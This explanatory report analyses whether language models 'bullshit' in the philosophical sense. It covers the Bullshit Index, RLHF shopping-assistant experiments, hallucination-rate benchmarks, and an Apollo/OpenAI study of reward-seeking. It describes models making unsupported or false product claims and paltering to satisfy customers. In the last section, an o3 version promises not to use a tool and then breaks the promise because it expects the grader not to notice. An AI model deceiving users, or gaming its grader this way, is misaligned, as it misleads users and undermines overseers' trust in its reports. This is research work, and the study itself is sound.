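Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) object to the reliance on Frankfurt and think that Hicks and his co-authors reach their conclusion too quickly. In *Output first*, Wyatt (2026) sets out Gunkel and Coghlan's three reasons for judging what a model produces instead of how it produces it. First, models tuned for correctness do appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Second, comparing a model with a human bullshitter treats the model too much like a person, because the human could have cared about the truth and it is doubtful that the model could. Third, if everything a model produces is bullshit, the word no longer separates its bad answers from its good ones.

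Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude, Anthropic's model, reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Hicks and his co-authors have to call both outputs bullshit, but most people would use the word only for the list.

Wyatt builds on Cova's view that bullshit seems to contribute more to an inquiry than it does. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented list is bullshit but the review is not. Wyatt counts an entity as bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not, and concludes that models are bullshitters only in a rather weak sense and only in some contexts. For example,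 a model trained only on medical articles, and trained to always answer, is disposed to produce bullshit if someone asks when Sally Hemings was born, while a model with plenty of information about early American history is not.

This proposal avoids the problem of machine minds, but it also erases distinctions that made the concept useful. Ben's honest mistake, based on an out-of-date timetable, is bullshit because it did nothing to further the hospital visitor's inquiry. Carla's deliberate lie is bullshit too, but Dev's lucky guess is not, because it got the visitor to the hospital. Under the proposal's account of bullshitting, whether a guesser is bullshitting also depends, oddly, on how many options he has. Someone who picks at random from three bus lines is bullshitting because he is wrong two times in three, but with only two lines he would be wrong half the time and would not be bullshitting.

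Wyatt grants that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive and that a more sophisticated account of the process might answer some of them. Stokke and Fallis's definition is a promising candidate for such an account because it defines bullshitting relative to a particular question, so a speaker who bullshits on one question need not be bullshitting in everything they say.

### A chatbot at the bus stop

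Suppose the visitor finds nobody at the stop and asks a chatbot on her phone which bus goes to the hospital. The chatbot has no access to a timetable, but it answers, "The 9 goes to the hospital, and it runs every ten minutes." Pages about the hospital in its training data often mentioned the 9, and the model learned that connection. It learned nothing about how often the 9 runs, and would have produced "every ten minutes" for almost any city bus.

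Stokke and Fallis's 2025 article doesn't discuss language models. Applying their 2017 definition to this answer is this report's own step, not one taken by them or by Hicks and his co-authors.

The definition's opening clause requires the speaker to contribute an answer. A chatbot meets this requirement if contributing only means ruling out possibilities for anyone who accepts the answer. That reading is too broad, because pebbles that happened to form a 9 on the pavement would also qualify if a superstitious visitor took them to rule out the 4 and the 12. Fisher distinguishes chatbots from pebbles on the grounds that chatbots' outputs fill the place of a reply in a conversation and that developers designed them to do so. If contributing also requires these features, only the chatbot contributes an answer. A stricter reader could insist that contributing an answer means proposing it for the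 common ground, and that only something with intentions can make a proposal. The definition would then not apply to a mindless chatbot, but that would not make the chatbot's answers trustworthy.

The definition also refers to the speaker's evidence. A model's evidence is better understood as the information it retained from training, plus anything in front of it, such as the user's message or a web page it just retrieved. The training data itself fits less well, because a model ordinarily can't access that text when it answers, just as a person can't access a book she read years ago and has forgotten. On this view, the chatbot has some evidence about which bus to take and none about how often it runs. The Bullshit Index, a 2025 measure, instead uses an estimate of the model's internal belief.

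Most of the disagreement is about "not concerned". There are at least three ways to read it.

On the simplest reading, having no concerns is enough. The wording supports this, because the definition is stated in terms of what the bullshitter lacks and doesn't mention an attitude of indifference. Landes (2025) argues similarly from Frankfurt in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, writing of language models that "There's nothing there to do the caring." Rocks would still not be bullshitters, since they don't contribute answers. But a pocket calculator is also designed to answer questions and has no concerns, so it would be bullshitting when it displays 408 for 17 × 24. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that the absence of a mind alone doesn't make an answer bullshit.

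On another reading, bullshitting requires an actual attitude of indifference, like Dev's. Deciding whether a chatbot bullshits then requires a theory of whether it has attitudes. If it has none, it can't bullshit, however carelessly it produces its answers.

A third reading replaces the requirement of concern with a requirement that the evidence help determine the answer. This departs from what Stokke and Fallis wrote, since in a human speaker such dependence is only a symptom of concern, but it gives sensible results. The calculator is not bullshitting, because its display depends on the arithmetic. The chatbot is not bullshitting about which bus to take, because it would have named the 12 if the information it retained had pointed to the 12. It is bullshitting about how often the bus runs, even if the bus does run every ten minutes. The same sentence therefore gets a separate verdict for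 each question it answers, and neither verdict applies to the chatbot as a whole.

A chatbot can also bullshit when everything it says is true. Suppose the visitor uses a wheelchair and asks whether the 9 has a ramp. The chatbot answers that the bus company takes accessibility seriously and has fitted ramps to many of its buses. Both statements are true and well supported, but together they suggest that the 9 has a ramp. If the chatbot suggested this without using any information about the 9, it is bullshitting relative to her question, much as Bea was about Smith's girlfriend. If the model had information that the 9 has no ramp, and gave the vaguer reply because of it, the case is closer to misleading. Answering "I don't know whether the 9 has a ramp" would be neither bullshitting nor misleading.

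### What training rewards

Hicks and his co-authors also made an argument from design, which does not depend on whether a model has a mind. They wrote that models "are not designed to represent the world at all". This was already a strong claim about a chatbot that people used to look things up, and later training methods have made it harder to defend. When developers reward a model for correct answers to checkable questions, they are training it directly for accuracy. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the check is reliable, the expected reward is the probability of being right.

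Hicks and his co-authors knew that OpenAI planned to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubted that this would completely solve the problem, and wondered whether the result would still be a large language model or some broader form of AI. They could say the same of models trained on checkable answers, but that would concede that the argument from design applies only to an older kind of system. They could also say that the newer models still don't care about truth and only produce whatever earned a reward. That reply relies on the models' lack of a mind, and a similar human case weakens it. A clerk at the bus company may check the timetable only because she will lose her job if she gets it wrong. She is still concerned that her answer match her evidence, and the 2017 definition does not require a noble reason for that concern.

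However, accuracy alone does not settle whether a model is bullshitting. Dev gave the right answer and was still bullshitting, unlike Ben, who was simply mistaken. A high score is good evidence that information about the world shapes a model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model answers when it lacks that information. As Wyatt notes, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a model has no idea which of the three buses is right, a random guess earns 1/3 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would earn 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, and it would be better not to answer. So a reward for accuracy can train a model to use evidence when it has some, as Ana did, and to bullshit like Dev when it has none.

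Accuracy also affects what a listener can learn. Landes argues that people can often infer the truth from a liar whose habits they know, but not from a bullshitter, whose words have no such connection to the truth. He recommends using chatbots for things that users can check themselves, such as computer code. The advice is sound, but a chatbot that is right about bus routes 95 times in 100 gives decent evidence even to someone who can't check its answers. So either such answers are not bullshit, or bullshit can be more informative than Landes allows.

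DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, attributes the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeVilling argues that raters prefer helpful, polished and confident answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so a model learns to sound knowledgeable. When asked for the time in Tokyo, one commercial model gave a time to the minute and disclosed that it had no access to real-time data only after the user objected. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference" because it comes from the reward and does not require the model to have intentions.

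This is a better argument than one based on next-word prediction alone, since it identifies a specific pressure away from the truth. But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that the preferences used in training do not encode truth at all. That claim is much more plausible for questions that raters cannot check than for ones they can.

DeVilling's most useful point survives these objections. A model might be 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and get 35 of them right. Its confidence would then be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", users cannot tell these answers from ones that are almost certain. DeVilling proposes dividing how confident an answer sounds by how well the evidence supports it. A result well above 1 would indicate overconfidence, although DeVilling concedes that nobody yet has a good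 way to measure the support.

In Stokke and Fallis's terms, an unhedged answer can address two questions at once. "The 9" answers "Which bus?", and its tone suggests an answer to "How sure is that?" A model might choose the bus based on its evidence but use the same assured tone whether that evidence is strong or weak. If concern is read as dependence on evidence, the model would then be bullshitting only about how sure the answer is. DeVilling supports the diagnosis with a few transcripts and no new experiments, and a transcript alone cannot show whether a model had better information than its answer conveyed.

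## Experiments on whether models' answers follow what they take to be true

Testing whether a model had better information than its answer conveyed requires measuring the answer and the information separately. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Bullshit*, with models playing sales assistants and advisers. They use Frankfurt's definition and do not cite Stokke and Fallis, so comparing their results with the 2017 definition goes beyond their own work. They treat a model as an agent that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, because it has an "effective belief" (how it internally represents the facts) and an "effective intent" (which outcomes it prioritises).

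### How the Bullshit Index works

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has an OLED screen. The researchers separately ask the same model a multiple-choice question about the screen, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and treat the probability it assigns to "1" as its belief. Another language model reads the chatbot's reply to the customer and classifies what it claimed. The Bullshit Index (BI) then measures how loosely the claims are tied to the beliefs over many such cases:

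BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((M₁ − M₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model claimed were true, and M₀ is the average belief in those it claimed were false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements claimed to be true. The result, r, is a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose a speaker believes four statements with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so σ is about 0.316. An honest speaker claims that the first two are true and the others false. M₁ is then 0.8, M₀ is 0.2 and q is 0.5, so r = (0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5 ≈ 0.95 and the index is 0.05. The index is slightly above 0 because the speaker answers "true" to both of the first two statements, despite believing one more strongly than the other. The table compares this speaker with three others.

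| Speaker | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | true | true | false | false | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Consistent liar | false | false | true | true | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | true | false | false | true | 0 | 1 |
| Always says yes | true | true | true | true | undefined | undefined |

The consistent liar gets the same low score as the honest speaker because the formula ignores the sign of r. Liang and colleagues intended this, and it agrees with the 2017 definition, under which someone concerned to give false answers is not bullshitting. An honest mistake like Ben's also scores low, since his claim matches his belief.

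The formula gives no result for a speaker who always says yes, which may be the plainest case of indifference, because there are no "false" claims to average. It also fails for someone like Dev if he is equally unsure about every statement, because σ is then zero. It can't represent an honest "I don't know" either, since it allows only answers of "true" or "false".

Jerry and Louise, who say whatever suits them regardless of the facts, would get identical scores because the index uses only beliefs and claims. If they held the same four beliefs on four occasions, said the convenient thing on the first three and admitted the truth on the last, both would score 0.27. Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test distinguishes them by their reasons for speaking.

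The index also describes a model's behaviour over a set of questions, whereas the definition applies to one answer to one question. If a shop's chatbot were careful about prices but made up delivery times, an index calculated over both would be a middling number.

### Training for satisfied customers

The main experiment used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 shopping scenarios. Each has three products with eight attributes, and the customer can see only the prices. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three versions of the assistant's private information about the cheapest product, in which the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified. They then tested two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7b (2023) and Llama-3-8b (2024), before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Both models were small even then and are now very old by the standards of the field.

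The table gives the percentage of replies in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its rate of positive claims rose from 22.3 to 79.1 per cent when the feature was unspecified, and from 18.8 to 70.9 per cent when it was absent. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models' multiple-choice answers did not get correspondingly worse, and Liang and colleagues conclude that training had made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

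The table is better evidence about bullshitting than the index, because the researchers controlled what information the model had and so did not have to estimate its beliefs. Before RLHF, the model made positive claims 75.7 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent. After RLHF, the difference was only 29.9 points. If concern for truth means that the evidence helps determine the answer, the model lost much of that concern but not all of it.

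The 2017 definition also treats the two kinds of unsupported claim differently. When the feature was unspecified, the model was in Dev's position. It had no evidence for its confident "yes", which may well be bullshit. When the feature was absent, the model's position was closer to that of Louise, who is only lying on the 2017 account but may also be bullshitting on the 2025 one. RLHF multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 in the unspecified cases and about 16 in the absent ones.

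More than 80 per cent of the trained model's replies got the top satisfaction rating. The experiment shows how rewarding a model for pleasing people can affect its answers when those people cannot check them. It doesn't show that every form of RLHF has this effect, much less that current chatbots behave like Llama-3-8b, since developers now also reward answers that a program has checked.

### Four forms of bullshit

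Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive text with no substance, such as a description of a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure".
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering is misleading someone by means of true statements, such as advertising a fund's strong past returns and omitting its high risks.
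- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

They counted these forms in Marketplace and in two other test sets. BullshitEval, which they wrote, has 2,400 scenarios, which combine six kinds of question, four versions of the background information and 100 imaginary assistants. The assistants include car dealers, financial advisers and dating coaches. Political Neutrality, which other researchers compiled, covers human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories. RLHF made all four forms more common in all three sets, but the increase was by far the largest in Marketplace, where it had trained the assistant to please shoppers.

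| Form | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

Only unverified claims clearly fit the 2017 definition. In one scenario, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the product list did not specify whether the cheapest one had it. The trained model told the customer that all three microwaves had one. This answered the customer's question, but the model had no evidence that the cheapest microwave had the button.

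Empty rhetoric and weasel words usually fail to address the question. "This car is eye-catching" rules out nothing about whether the engine works, and "Option B may have the filter" leaves both possibilities open, so neither is an answer in Stokke's terms. Such statements count as bullshit only on the broader reading of "contributes" needed to cover Carson's evasive politician.

Paltering addresses the question by implication. Like the chatbot's reply about wheelchair ramps, it can be misleading or bullshitting, depending on whether the assistant used the facts it had. The distinction matters because paltering did the most damage to buyers' decisions. Before RLHF, it was about as harmful as unverified claims. After RLHF, its estimated harm nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89 on the researchers' scale, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed.

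The counts for weasel words are the least trustworthy. The instructions for spotting them list qualifiers such as "some", "might" and "could", but an honest assistant should say "it might" about a feature its list doesn't specify. Similarly, the researchers found weasel words in between 36 and 83 per cent of replies about political opinions, depending on the model, but some of those replies may have been suitably cautious rather than evasive.

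OpenAI's o3-mini, which was also one of the models under test, did the counting. To check it, the researchers had 1,200 people judge 30 scenarios, with ten people judging each form in each scenario. The people barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority verdict 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always did when at least eight people in ten agreed. So it may well identify blatant cases correctly, but many cases are less clear.

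### Asking the model to reason first

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On BullshitEval, it increased empty rhetoric and paltering in the models tested, even though it gives a model a chance to consult its information. The increases were largest in GPT-4o-mini, where empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 per cent and paltering by 11.5 per cent. Weasel words became less common in most models, and the effect on unverified claims varied. Telling an assistant to serve both the user and a company made all four forms of bullshit more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26 per cent in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

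These models, along with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. This is quite different from prompting an older model to write out its reasoning, so the chain-of-thought results may not apply to the newer models.

The researchers also calculated the Bullshit Index on BullshitEval. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, close to the maximum, and prompting made no significant difference. These scores are hard to interpret because leaving out a fact is different from denying it, and the calculation used only scenarios with an unwelcome fact, such as a fund's high risk, where the "claim" was whether the assistant disclosed that fact.

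The scores also have a statistical problem, because every fact was true in its scenario and a model that understood its instructions should have believed nearly all of them. An assistant that was about 98 per cent sure of each of 100 drawbacks and disclosed 90 could still score close to 1 if its ten omissions were unrelated to the tiny differences in its confidence. The published correlations don't match the scores either. They are −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.13 for GPT-4o, but the formula requires −0.048 and −0.013, so a decimal point is probably misplaced.

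Liang and colleagues acknowledge that scores near the maximum could hide real differences, that token probabilities may not fully capture what a model believes, and that the index currently suits fairly simple assistant tasks. Nobody seems to have published a replication or direct criticism of their work. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), a paper on labelling AI-generated text, cites the RLHF finding without testing it.

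### How often models guess

A model can also be indifferent to its evidence by answering when it has none. To stop tests from rewarding such guesses, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose changing how existing tests are scored rather than adding new hallucination tests. The larger the penalty for a wrong answer, the more confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) if it answers, which is positive only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

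Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, introduced a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that does penalise wrong answers. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and refusals. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines to answer 16. Its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60 per cent, although only 24 per cent of its responses were wrong.

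Models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent. Knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same benchmark. The rate can also change quickly within one company. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

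This range counts against any argument that language models must guess because of what they are, since one of these models nearly always declines when it cannot answer correctly and another usually doesn't. If the 2017 definition is read as requiring answers to depend on evidence, whether a model bullshits in this way has to be checked separately for each model. The figures are irrelevant on the view that anything without a mind is automatically indifferent to truth, which implies that Gemini 4 Argon bullshits even when it is right.

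The rate is still an imperfect measure of bullshitting. A wrong answer may be a guess, like Dev's, or an honest mistake, like Ben's, based on false information that the model picked up in training. Lucky guesses don't count towards the rate, and a model that refused every question would score 0 per cent. Other measures of hallucination give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent later the same day.

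### What the model expects to be rewarded

These measurements don't show why a model gives the answer it does. The shopping assistant might have said "yes" out of habit, or because it represented the customer's rating as something to aim for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI developed a way to test for the second kind of explanation.

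Researchers tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not put the information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

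Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool on a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
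|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The pattern was similar in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify figures in regulatory reports. The researchers chose one transcript from the late version as an illustration. In it, the model recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

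Højmark and colleagues write about reward-seeking and honesty and do not discuss bullshitting. It is reasonable to infer that their result applies to it, because the 2025 test also depends on a speaker's reasons. The late version's honesty depended heavily on the reward it expected, so a user could fairly complain, as Tom could to Louise, that it was only saying "I promise" to get the job done.

But a model can seek reward without being indifferent to truth, like the clerk who checks the timetable only to keep her job. It has a reason to follow its evidence if it believes its grader rewards accuracy, and a reason to ignore that evidence if it believes the grader rewards pleasing the customer.

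The 2025 test also varies what a speaker believes about her own claim, whereas the researchers varied only what the model believed about rewards. A promise is also an odd case for a definition about answering questions. A closer test would give one copy of a shopping assistant documents stating that a vacuum cleaner has a certain filter and another copy documents stating that it doesn't, then vary what each believes about the grader. If both copies told customers that the vacuum had the filter, and both stopped when they believed the grader rewarded accuracy, that would be good evidence that they had been speaking for the same sort of reason as Louise.

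The o3 result comes from a single training run and fairly short tasks, and the researchers cannot rule out that the invented documents changed the model in other ways. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more salient, so the individual percentages are harder to interpret than the growth in the gap between them. The versions tested were also intermediate and had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.
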